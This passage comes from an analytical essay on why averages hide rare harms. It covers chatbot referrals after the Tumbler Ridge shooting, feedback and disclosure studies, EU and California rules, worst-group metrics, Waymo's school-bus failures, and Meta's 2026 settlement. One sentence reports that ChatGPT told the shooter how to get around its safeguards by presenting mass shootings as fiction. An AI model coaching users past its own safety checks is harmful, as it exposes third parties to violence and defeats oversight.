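The final step, a ban, also failed. A ban blocks one account but does not protect the people its user might hurt, and Van Rootselaar had a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. Sam Altman later told the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

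The government of British Columbia is suing OpenAI and claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, could have prevented the attack, as Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. The government may be right, but we can't know what the police would have done in June with a report about violent conversations, or whether their response would still have made a difference in February. It is also hard to say where the threshold should have been, because a lower one also sends the police to people who would never have hurt anyone. Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's statement of April 2026 gives the number of accounts the company reviews or refers.

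The chat logs may soon settle part of this. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of them, which OpenAI had fought to keep sealed. If Van Rootselaar described a plan before the ban, the reviewers misapplied a threshold that may have been adequate. If she only described violent scenes, the threshold was the problem. Mother Jones reported, according to The Canadian Press, that ChatGPT also told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. That would be a separate fault in the product, which better referrals would not fix.

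OpenAI's April statement sets out its current procedure. Software flags an account, and trained reviewers dismiss the case, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. If the investigation reveals an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI tells the police. On paper, this covers the first four steps. The company promises to keep improving its criteria, but it describes no way to check whether its bans and referrals prevent harm.

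### Does feedback change what people do?

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often records fail to change anything, because nobody sues over a harm that a good record prevented. Medicine has much better evidence, from hundreds of trials of audit and feedback, in which somebody measures how often doctors or other health workers follow recommended practice and tells them the result.

*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 292 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. In the 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback and reported suitable results, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. If 60 of every 100 patients had been getting the recommended treatment, feedback would typically raise that to about 63. The middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so in about a quarter of them feedback made no difference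 or made care worse. An average weighted towards larger studies was higher, at 6.2 points.

These programmes gave the figures to the people who could change the treatment, and more than half also educated clinicians. A hospital that only filed the same figures could hardly expect to do better.

The reviewers also found that feedback had larger effects when it covered a person's own patients instead of a whole team's, which makes it clear who should respond. Comparing people with top performers or a set benchmark also helped, perhaps because it gave them a threshold, while comparing them with the average did not clearly help. Effects were also larger when a trusted local colleague was involved and when people got support and a plan for improving. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which the reviewers had not expected. These patterns come from comparing different trials,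 so some may reflect other differences, such as how motivated the hospitals were.

Feedback can work without any penalty. Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016), in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics in general practice*, tested a letter from England's chief medical officer in a trial of 1,581 general practices that were among the heaviest prescribers. In the letter, the chief medical officer told doctors that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices in their area and suggested three alternatives to prescribing. Over six months, practices that got the letter prescribed 3.3% fewer antibiotics than those that didn't.

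That is a good result for a letter, and it shows that people sometimes act without a penalty for inaction. But the doctors had little reason to resist, because they lost almost nothing by writing fewer prescriptions. Amazon's leaders would have had to accept slower work to carry out some of Project Soteria's proposals, and Meta would have had to give up revenue.

### Does publishing the figures help?

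Publishing performance data could put pressure on a system to fix its failures, since customers can leave and reporters can ask questions. *Impact of public release of performance data on the behaviour of healthcare consumers and providers* (Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and colleagues, 2018), a Cochrane review of the healthcare evidence, found only 12 studies that met its standards. Publishing the data seemed to make little or no difference to which providers patients used, though it may have slightly improved some patients' health. The reviewers had low confidence in all these findings and considered the evidence inadequate as a basis for policy.

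Publishing results can also make things worse. New York and Pennsylvania published the results of heart surgery at named hospitals, and surgeons could improve their figures by operating on healthier people. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that providers did select patients in this way. Health outcomes got worse overall, and the sickest patients did worst, at least in the short run. As with the hospital that sends people home too early, pressure to improve the figures harmed the patients it was supposed to protect.

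For years, the best-known evidence for disclosure came from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, because customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall.

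Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined this result with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards with or without them. When they applied the same method to other southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

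This removes the main evidence that the grades kept people out of hospital. It doesn't prove that the grades had no effect, and diners may still have avoided restaurants with a C in the window. Higher inspection scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens, because an inspector may give a struggling restaurant the extra point it needs for an A.

Stronger evidence that publicity helps comes from workplace safety. In 2009 OSHA, the American regulator, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a certain amount. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared cases just above that cutoff with cases just below it, which should be alike in other respects. After a press release, other workplaces complied better with the rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

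The press releases had several advantages over a table in an annual report. Each one named an employer and described a violation that an inspector had found independently. Other employers could avoid the same embarrassment by obeying existing rules. Restaurant grades also have advantages, since diners see them while choosing where to eat and can easily walk to the next restaurant.

Chatbot users rarely have either advantage. No company shows users a comparable figure for harmful conversations before they start chatting, and somebody in a crisis is unlikely to look for such a figure. People who are attached to a chatbot may not want to leave even if they see the figure. The children killed in Tumbler Ridge could not have protected themselves by choosing another chatbot, because the danger came from somebody else's account. Disclosure could still help parents choose a chatbot for their children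 if companies measured harm in the same way.

### What must follow a report to the authorities?

Two recent laws require companies to report on risks of this kind. The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook and Instagram. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. In outline, the two laws cover the six steps as follows:

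| Step | EU Digital Services Act (largest platforms) | California SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Assess serious risks every year, and before launching features likely to affect them critically | Have a procedure for suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
| Threshold | No number; measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" | A user expresses suicidal thoughts |
| Named owner | A head of compliance who reports to top management | None |
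| Authority | Top management must approve how the company handles risks | None specified |
| Cost for not acting | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Lawsuits by people whom a violation injures |
| Check | A yearly independent audit | A yearly report to the state from July 2027 |

The European law requires much more than monitoring outcomes. A platform that finds a serious risk, including one to minors or to mental health, must take steps to reduce it. If the auditors recommend changes, the company has a month to say what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why.

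But the platform writes the assessment and chooses which figures to include. It can report prevalence by views and leave out how many people saw the worst posts. The process is also slow. The first platforms had to finish their assessments in August 2023, and the public could not read them until November 2024. The European Commission imposed its first fine under the law in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million over misleading account badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The fine therefore doesn't show what happens to a platform that reports a risk and does too little about it.

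Another part of the same law is relevant to cases like Tumbler Ridge. It requires any service that hosts users' content to tell the authorities promptly if it learns of something that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life, including a crime that is likely to happen. Suspicion is a lower bar than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required. But the duty applies only to hosting services, and lawyers can argue about whether it covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

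SB 243 requires companies to respond immediately when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. A company may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring these users to a crisis service. It must publish the details of the procedure on its website. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

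Companies have to disclose much less in the yearly report. They must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe their procedures. The office will publish the data, but the law doesn't specify what number would be too high or what the office should do about it. Companies also don't have to find out whether anyone contacted a crisis service after a referral.

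A rising total of referrals could mean that more users are in danger, that the software is better at recognising them, or that the same people are being referred repeatedly. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. Under a rule like California's, each of those referrals could have counted toward the company's total, but the total would not have shown that he had died.

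## Which measures would show these harms, and what do they cost everyone else?

California would learn more from its yearly reports if companies had to say how many of the users they referred were still in danger a week later. But somebody would have to contact those users, and many of them would not want a chatbot company to do it. Most measures that could reveal a rare or hidden harm have a similar drawback. They may invade privacy, produce false alarms, or make the product slightly worse for everyone else.

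### Scoring the group that does worst

An organisation that already suspects who is at risk can report the score of the worst-off group beside the average. For a model that makes predictions, the worst-group error is

max over groups g of (errors in group g ÷ people in group g).

Developers can also train a model to reduce this number instead of its average error. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises a model's error on the least favourable mix of people it might plausibly be used on.

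In one task in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2020), a model had to decide whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Fewer than 1% of the training photographs showed blond men, so a model could score well while never labelling a man as blond.

| What training minimised | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 95.8% | 37.8% |
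| Worst-group error | 93.5% | 86.7% |

If 85 of every 10,000 photographs show blond men, a model trained with DRO classifies at least 41 more of those 85 correctly but 230 fewer photographs correctly overall. It therefore makes about six extra mistakes about other people for each additional blond man it classifies correctly. A wrong guess about hair colour does little harm, but if the model were diagnosing cancer, the developer would have to decide whether that trade-off was acceptable.

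Large neural networks can memorise their training data, which leaves almost no error in any group for DRO to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues got large gains only when they also kept the network from fitting its training data too closely. Idrissi and colleagues later found, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022), that showing the model equal numbers of examples from each group worked about as well. A developer who knows which group is doing badly can therefore sometimes improve its results with little extra effort.

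### When nobody can name the group

Developers often don't know their users' demographics. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) addresses this problem. It describes a spiral in which people leave a service that works badly for them, the next round of training has fewer examples of people like them, and the service gets worse for the similar users who remain. The average error may look acceptable throughout.

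"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" proposes a version of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) that needs no group labels. The developer chooses α, the smallest share of the population that a protected group can make up, and trains the model to minimize its error on the mix of users it serves worst, among all mixes within a fixed distance of the real one. The distance is large enough to include any group that makes up at least α of the population. In practice, training concentrates on the users for whom the model makes the largest errors. In a test with an autocomplete system, this made users who wrote in a minority dialect more satisfied.

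A simpler relative is the average outcome of the worst-off share α, which people in finance call expected shortfall. If Y is an outcome of which more is better, this tail average is

T(α) = max over c of [c − E(max(0, c − Y)) / α].

The best c is the score that separates the worst-off fraction α of users from everyone else, and the formula subtracts from c the average amount by which those users fall below it. No group containing at least a fraction α of users can have an average score below the tail average T(α), because the lowest scorers make up the worst possible group of that size. A good tail average therefore rules out a poor average in any group that large, including groups nobody has thought of.

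This measure works only with the right outcome, though. In the invented service with the 60% return rate, 40% of users don't come back on a given day under the old version, so the worst-off 2% score zero before and after the change, whatever happens to them.

The lowest-scoring users may also not be the ones the change hurt. If the lowest 5% of users score under 20 out of 100, someone who drops from 80 to 40 isn't among them. A tail average doesn't solve the problem that makes the fraction harmed unknowable. And if α is very small, the tail may consist largely of faulty records.

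An organisation could list more groups instead, but 20 yes-or-no traits produce more than a million combinations. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, adds that two people in the same demographic group can reasonably react to the same answer in opposite ways. A chatbot could learn what hurts each person, but Cha warns that minority users would then have to do more of the explaining and disclose more about themselves.

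### Inequality in A/B tests

LinkedIn has applied a measure from the economics of income to its experiments. Saint-Jacques and colleagues describe it in *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020). For N users whose outcomes x₁ to x_N have mean μ, the Atkinson index is

A = 1 − (1/μ) × [(1/N) × Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)),

where ε, which here can't equal 1, sets how much weight goes to people with low values. Everything after 1/μ is the "equivalent equal level". If everyone had exactly this much, the result would be as good, by the chosen ε, as the real unequal one. An index of zero means perfect equality.

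In this invented example, ε is 2 and everyone starts with 10 sessions a month:

| Change | Mean sessions | Equivalent equal level | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| One user in 10 falls to 1 session, the rest rise to 11.5 | 10.45 | 5.61 | 0.46 |
| Two users in 1,000 fall to 1 session, the rest rise to 10.2 | 10.18 | 10.02 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the mean improves, but the equivalent equal level falls sharply. In the third row, both improve, so the index does little to reveal harm to two users in a thousand. The index is still a kind of average, so it can dilute a harm.

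The measure's main advantage is that it is inexpensive to compute. Saint-Jacques and colleagues computed it for thousands of LinkedIn experiments over more than a year, using data the company already had.

### Waiting longer and asking people

These formulas don't help if the harm takes a year to appear. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to start a new holdout group every year and keep it on the old version for at least 12 months. The platform would then compare the group with other users on how many still used the product, what they said about their experiences, and measures such as well-being.

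Withholding a safety improvement would be hard to defend, so Moehring and colleagues exempt changes meant only to prevent direct and immediate harm. They also recommend including extra people from higher-risk groups, such as minors and the heaviest 1% or even 0.1% of users, because a holdout that is large enough overall may contain too few of them. To detect a fall from 13% to 12% in the share of young teenagers who get unwanted sexual advances, a platform would need about 17,000 of them in each group.

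Companies sometimes run experiments that last for years. Meta, for example, kept some Facebook users free of ads, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these users valued the service about as much, on average, as users who saw ads.

A platform could make the year's changes look like a success by letting the holdout group's feed slowly get worse. It could do this by no longer updating the software that chooses posts for that group. Moehring and colleagues therefore want an independent auditor to inspect both versions of the software every year.

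Regulators can also survey people about their experiences online without data from the platforms, as Britain and Australia already do regularly. These surveys have the same weaknesses as Bejar's at Instagram. They also miss people who have died or are too ill to answer, and few are large enough to measure a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

### Pooling individual reports

A survey can ask only about problems that somebody has thought of, whereas people who write in can report anything that happened to them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which anyone affected by a particular AI product can report a bad experience, an administrator pools the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action.

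Their model is the American system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines. One case of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, since people also get it without being vaccinated. If there are more reports than the normal rate would predict, as there were for the COVID-19 vaccine, officials investigate that vaccine and that side effect.

Suppose a chatbot company normally gets four reports a week from people whom the chatbot encouraged to stop taking medication. After an update, it gets 15. If the reports are independent, the chance of 15 or more in an ordinary week is about one in 50,000. The company could watch 1,000 such topics and expect a false alarm only about once a year. It can therefore detect from a few reports a change that it would need data from millions of users to detect in the return rate.

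But a news story can also cause a surge in reports. And since most people never complain, 15 reports could represent 50 cases or 5,000. So pooled reports are better for deciding what to investigate than for estimating how common a harm is.

Dai and colleagues say they know of no such system in mainstream use for AI. Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different products, so they can't show how one product behaves. Social media helped expose ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, but Dai and colleagues point out that a fault affecting a small share of users may never appear in a popular post.

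### Why most flags for a rare harm are wrong

Software that searches every conversation would not depend on anyone's willingness to complain. Its difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a harm affects one user in 10,000, and the software detects 99% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users:

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | 100 | 99 |
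| Not affected | 999,900 | 1,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 flags (9%) are correct. With a specificity of 99%, fewer than 1% would be correct. Even at 99.99%, only about half would be.

OpenAI describes the same problem in a note to its estimates of users in distress. It faces a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations it catches. To get useful recall, it has to accept some false positives. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

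A 9% hit rate may be good enough for showing a helpline number, but not for sending the police. If employees read the conversations first, they can dismiss many false alarms, but they will also have read the private thoughts of 1,000 people who were in no danger.

An organisation that only wants to count cases can subtract the false flags:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

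In the example, this gives (0.0010989 − 0.001) / 0.989, or one in 10,000, which is the true rate. But if the true specificity is 99.89% and the analyst still assumes 99.9%, that error of a hundredth of a percentage point doubles the estimated number of people in distress to two in 10,000.

Comparing two versions of a product is safer, because the false flags are about equally common in both and mostly cancel out. They still add noise, which increases the number of users an A/B test needs to detect a doubling from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The test would need about 235,000 users in each arm with perfect detection, but about 1.8 million with this software. Large companies have that many users and can publish the comparison without identifying anybody.

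### When the new measure becomes the target

Any of these measures could become unreliable if managers' bonuses depended on it (Goodhart's law). For example, a service can raise the score of its lowest-scoring group by driving those people away.

*Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) illustrates both the appeal of a better measure and the trouble with optimising it. The paper simulates 240 users in several communities who post harmless, productive or dangerous material. Software labels the posts, sometimes wrongly, and a moderator punishes users whose posts are labelled dangerous. About 12% of the users are "bridges" who link communities that otherwise have little contact.

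Itkin compared perfect labels with labels that wrongly marked 20% of harmless and 35% of productive posts as dangerous. The total usefulness of posts hardly changed, staying between 2.211 and 2.216 across every kind of labelling Itkin tried (p = 0.96). But a "governance loss", which adds up missed dangers and wrongful punishments among the bridges plus the burden of enforcement, more than doubled, from 0.039 to 0.088.

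This shows dilution, but it isn't strong evidence for the new measure. Itkin acknowledges that the governance loss detects what it was built to detect. Itkin says in the abstract that a system can score well on every standard accuracy metric and still do this damage, yet in the simulation, ordinary error rates for the whole population also revealed the problem. The error rates in the model don't depend on a user's position, so bridges were no more likely than anyone else to be mislabelled. In the basic version, dangerous posts by bridges spread no further than other people's. They spread further when Itkin added contagion and more links between communities, but so did posts by other well-connected users. Itkin used no data from real platforms.

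Itkin also let the moderator learn how harshly to punish bridges, with a reward based on error rates among them. The moderator settled on about one and a half times the normal punishment whether the labels were good or bad. Harsher punishment raised the reward by reducing dangerous activity. Although the reward covered the right users, it didn't count the harm of punishing innocent people more harshly.

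### Should the average decide after all?

Many people would give the average more weight than this. Protecting the worst-off can do more total harm to everyone else, as with the six extra mistakes for every blond man. A company that delays a useful medical chatbot for a year to protect two users in a thousand also harms the people the chatbot would have helped, who are missing from the company's data too.

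The philosophical case for adding up benefits starts from the idea that everyone counts equally. If enough people each gain a little, their gains can outweigh one person's large loss. The economist John Harsanyi supported this with a thought experiment in which someone chooses a policy without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone it affects. He argued that a rational person would choose the policy with the highest expected welfare, which is also the one with the highest average welfare.

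T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that small benefits to many people can't be added up to outweigh a serious harm to one. His view, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. He imagines Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station and getting painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If we add up the viewers' disappointment, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

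Scanlon gives numbers some weight. If we can save either one person or two from the same harm, he says we should save the two. But comparing complaints one by one gets difficult when nobody knows in advance who will be hurt. Almost anything useful, including the World Cup, will injure somebody, and if everyone injured could veto the activity afterwards, hardly anything would be permissible.

Some contractualists therefore ask what each person could accept beforehand, given their own chances. If everyone runs the same small risk and expects to gain overall, everyone has a reason to agree, and the answer comes close to Harsanyi's. The two views differ when the risk falls on particular people. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, only the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement were going to get it, so even before the first conversation they had no favorable odds to weigh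 against their loss.

Neither view supports basing decisions on a convenient average. Harsanyi's argument requires an average of welfare that counts the harm in full, and a return rate doesn't measure that. If nobody has measured what the harmed users lost, the company can't claim that the benefits outweighed the losses.

When somebody has examined a trade-off, other people can dispute the figures or point out a cheaper alternative, although the trade-off may still be wrong. Meta's staff knew a good deal about what scam ads did when they worked under a limit on lost revenue. Few victims would accept that limit as a justification, but they can at least dispute it.

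### Waymo and the school buses

Robotaxis make a good test because their average is excellent. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
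|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

That is about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Waymo also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo calculated these figures itself, and no comparison between human and robot crash records is perfect, but it bases them on reports that federal rules require and lets outsiders check them.

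An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found a smaller but still large advantage. IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, counted crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million earlier miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, but 4% higher in Austin, Texas. A worst-group measure would have highlighted the Austin result, though it rested on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance at the study's average human rate, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

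Over the same period, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American drivers must normally wait while the bus's red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because a child may be crossing the road.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo's software is designed not to obstruct buses. A version released in August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, and they drove on. Waymo noticed the first such case on 22 September, identified the fault in October, and finished updating its cars on 17 November. In December, its safety board reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and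 decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone.

The crash rate could not have revealed the fault, however many miles Waymo drove, because an illegal pass that hits nobody does not count as a crash. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, the company would most likely have made hundreds before the first collision. That collision would then have been one of roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's total.

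By November 2025 the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would. The argument for adding up benefits gives Waymo a surprisingly good reason to refuse. By its own figures for Austin, there would be about 0.27 more injury crashes if human drivers drove 100,000 miles of its trips instead. Suppose its cars would have made two illegal passes over that distance, each with a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a child. Stopping the service would then prevent 0.002 collisions with children and cause 0.27 injury crashes, more than 100 times as many. The number of passes and the chance of a collision are invented, and some passengers might take a bus or stay at home instead, but granting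 the district's request could easily have made the streets more dangerous.

A contractualist might even agree, because the children at the bus stop also cross other roads, and a car that rarely hits pedestrians makes those roads safer for them too. But this calculation compares Waymo's service with no service. It doesn't justify driving past the bus, because the company could keep the service and have its cars wait. Waiting would delay a passenger by perhaps a minute, and in one later case the car had no passenger.

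That case happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the recall. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It messaged a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus, so Waymo would have looked normal compared with typical drivers on that street.

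A rule about a specific event doesn't depend on that comparison or need a large sample, since one video of a car passing a stop arm is enough to show a violation. Unlike a crash rate of 0.67 per million miles, it also gives engineers a particular fault to find, and it can lead to a correction before anybody is hurt.

Such rules work only for dangers that somebody has already recognised and can observe. The bus in the January case had cameras that record passing cars, and a district without them might have reported no violations. Other Waymo recalls concern cars that could drive into standing water on faster roads or enter closed construction zones on freeways. A rule about school buses would not have caught either problem. In both cases Waymo restricted where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix, a narrower response than stopping the service.

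A rule about events also lets people check whether a repair worked. Austin officials said that five of the 19 passes came after Waymo had told them the software was fixed, according to The Washington Times. In November 2026 the regulator opened a new investigation into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known incidents had happened after the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The cars may now wait for school buses, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation is issued only if someone records the violation and the police act on it.

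## What makes an organisation act on harms that its metrics do not show?

American law requires a carmaker to report and fix any safety defect it finds, even if its average crash rate is low. So Waymo had a legal duty to deal with its school-bus fault even before a car hit anyone. Most of the other organisations in these examples had no such duty. They may still act if they expect to pay for the harm later, if somebody has the power to stop a release, if a rule limits how the product or workplace can run, or if the people affected can overturn a decision.

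### When paying for harm is cheaper than preventing it

Suppose a product does $1 million of harm to each of 5,000 people, or $5 billion in all, and a safeguard costing $300 million would prevent it. Society would be better off with the safeguard. But if only 2% of the victims win compensation, the firm expects to pay 100 people $1 million each, or $100 million, so it expects to save $200 million by leaving the safeguard out.

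A figure as low as 2% is plausible for many of the harms described so far. Victims have to realise that the product hurt them, find a lawyer, and prove that they would have been better off without it, which nobody can observe directly.

The standard remedy in economics, which Polinsky and Shavell (1998) set out in *Punitive Damages*, is to multiply the damages by one over the chance that the firm has to pay. Here the multiplier is 50, which brings the expected payment up to the full $5 billion. Changing this firm's decision takes much less, since its expected payment only has to exceed $300 million:

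| What happens after the harm | Expected payment | Does the firm buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of victims win their full loss | $100 million | No |
| The same 2% win 50 times their loss | $5 billion | Yes |
| A class action covers 60% of victims and pays a fifth of each loss | $600 million | Yes |
| 2% win their full loss, and there is a 10% chance of a $3 billion state penalty | $400 million | Yes |

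A class action is one lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. It works well against a hidden fee that every customer paid, but less well against a chatbot, because each user had a different conversation and history. Many companies also make customers agree to settle disputes one at a time through private arbitration, and the US Supreme Court has generally allowed this since 2011. State attorneys general can still sue, because they never agreed to those terms.

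Delay weakens these incentives. If the firm in the last row expects to pay the $400 million in five years and discounts future money at 10% a year, the payment is equivalent to only about $248 million today, and the firm again refuses the safeguard. A manager who expects to change jobs before then may discount the payment further.

Companies seem to respond to lawsuits. Meta turned on Take a Break for teenagers by default a year after the states sued it, and OpenAI introduced parental alerts soon after Adam Raine's parents sued it. But both companies also faced bad publicity and the prospect of new laws, so we can't tell how much the lawsuits contributed.

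### What Meta agreed to

The states' case against Meta ended on 26 August 2026, eight days after the trial began. Meta will pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that the judge signed the consent judgment that day and it took effect the next. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains that the $18 billion figure in some reports includes a separate agreement with Texas.

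Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The maximum payment is about 8.5% of one year's revenue, but Meta will pay it over ten years, at roughly 0.85% a year. Even that yearly share is nearly six times the limit of 0.15% of revenue placed on Meta's anti-scam team. The full settlement is also more than 12 times the largest comparable settlement of the previous four years (Fortune, 2026), so a company that had estimated its risk from past cases would have greatly underestimated it.

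The money can deter other companies, and it may make Meta more careful about the next lawsuit. But the amount doesn't depend on how many teenagers Instagram harms from now on. Any direct effect on them has to come from the changes that the judgment requires:

| Subject | Requirement for users under 18 | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | A parent can lift the cap; direct messages are exempt |
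| Night | No access from midnight to 6am | A parent can lift the block; direct messages are exempt |
| School hours | No push notifications from 8am to 3pm | Direct messages and security or safety alerts still come through |
| Likes | Hidden counts by default | Posts can still receive likes |
| Age checks | Within a year, distinguish under-13s, teenagers and adults to a set accuracy | Some errors will remain |
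| Complaints | Respond to 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours | No such deadline for the other 10% |
| Feed and autoplay | Offer a feed without personalised recommendations, and a way to turn autoplay off | The teenager or a parent has to choose them |

The defaults are a big improvement on Take a Break, which only 1.8% of teenagers used at one point. Minnesota calls the two-hour limit a "hard cap", though Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says a parent can remove it. The exemption for direct messages lets teenagers reach friends and family, but most of the unwanted sexual advances in Instagram's own survey came through direct messages. Meta says it will make it harder for suspicious adults to find and contact teenagers, which addresses that problem more directly than a time limit could.

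*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes a throughput target for handling complaints. If a girl reports a stranger's message and quickly gets a refusal, her complaint counts as a success, and the slowest 10% of responses could include the hardest cases. Someone would have to check whether the responses helped.

In Fortune's *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (2026), Arturo Bejar said that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". He preferred the section on age checks because it includes goals and independent testing. Meta promises to regularly evaluate how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences, but its announcement gives no target for reducing them.

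### Who checks on Meta?

According to Fortune (2026), the parties must choose an independent auditor to monitor compliance for five years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor can see raw data and internal communications, question staff, and take concerns straight to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding, but the courts keep the power to enforce the judgment.

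This covers more of the steps between detection and action than a yearly report does. It also lets the states check whether the new features work, not only whether Meta installed them. The public will see much less. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) says there will be public summaries, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects the audit reports to stay confidential.

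Meta has six months, until late February 2027, to make the product changes. Nobody can yet say whether it has complied or whether teenagers are better off.

Meta will owe about $5 billion of the payment only if competitors such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and make comparable payments. Meta's own daily limit would then fall to one hour. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, even though their agreement would cost it billions. Some of that is surely public relations, but a company that is the only one to restrict teenagers can expect them to spend the time on another app. A limit that applies to every competitor removes much of that disadvantage.

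### The states sue OpenAI

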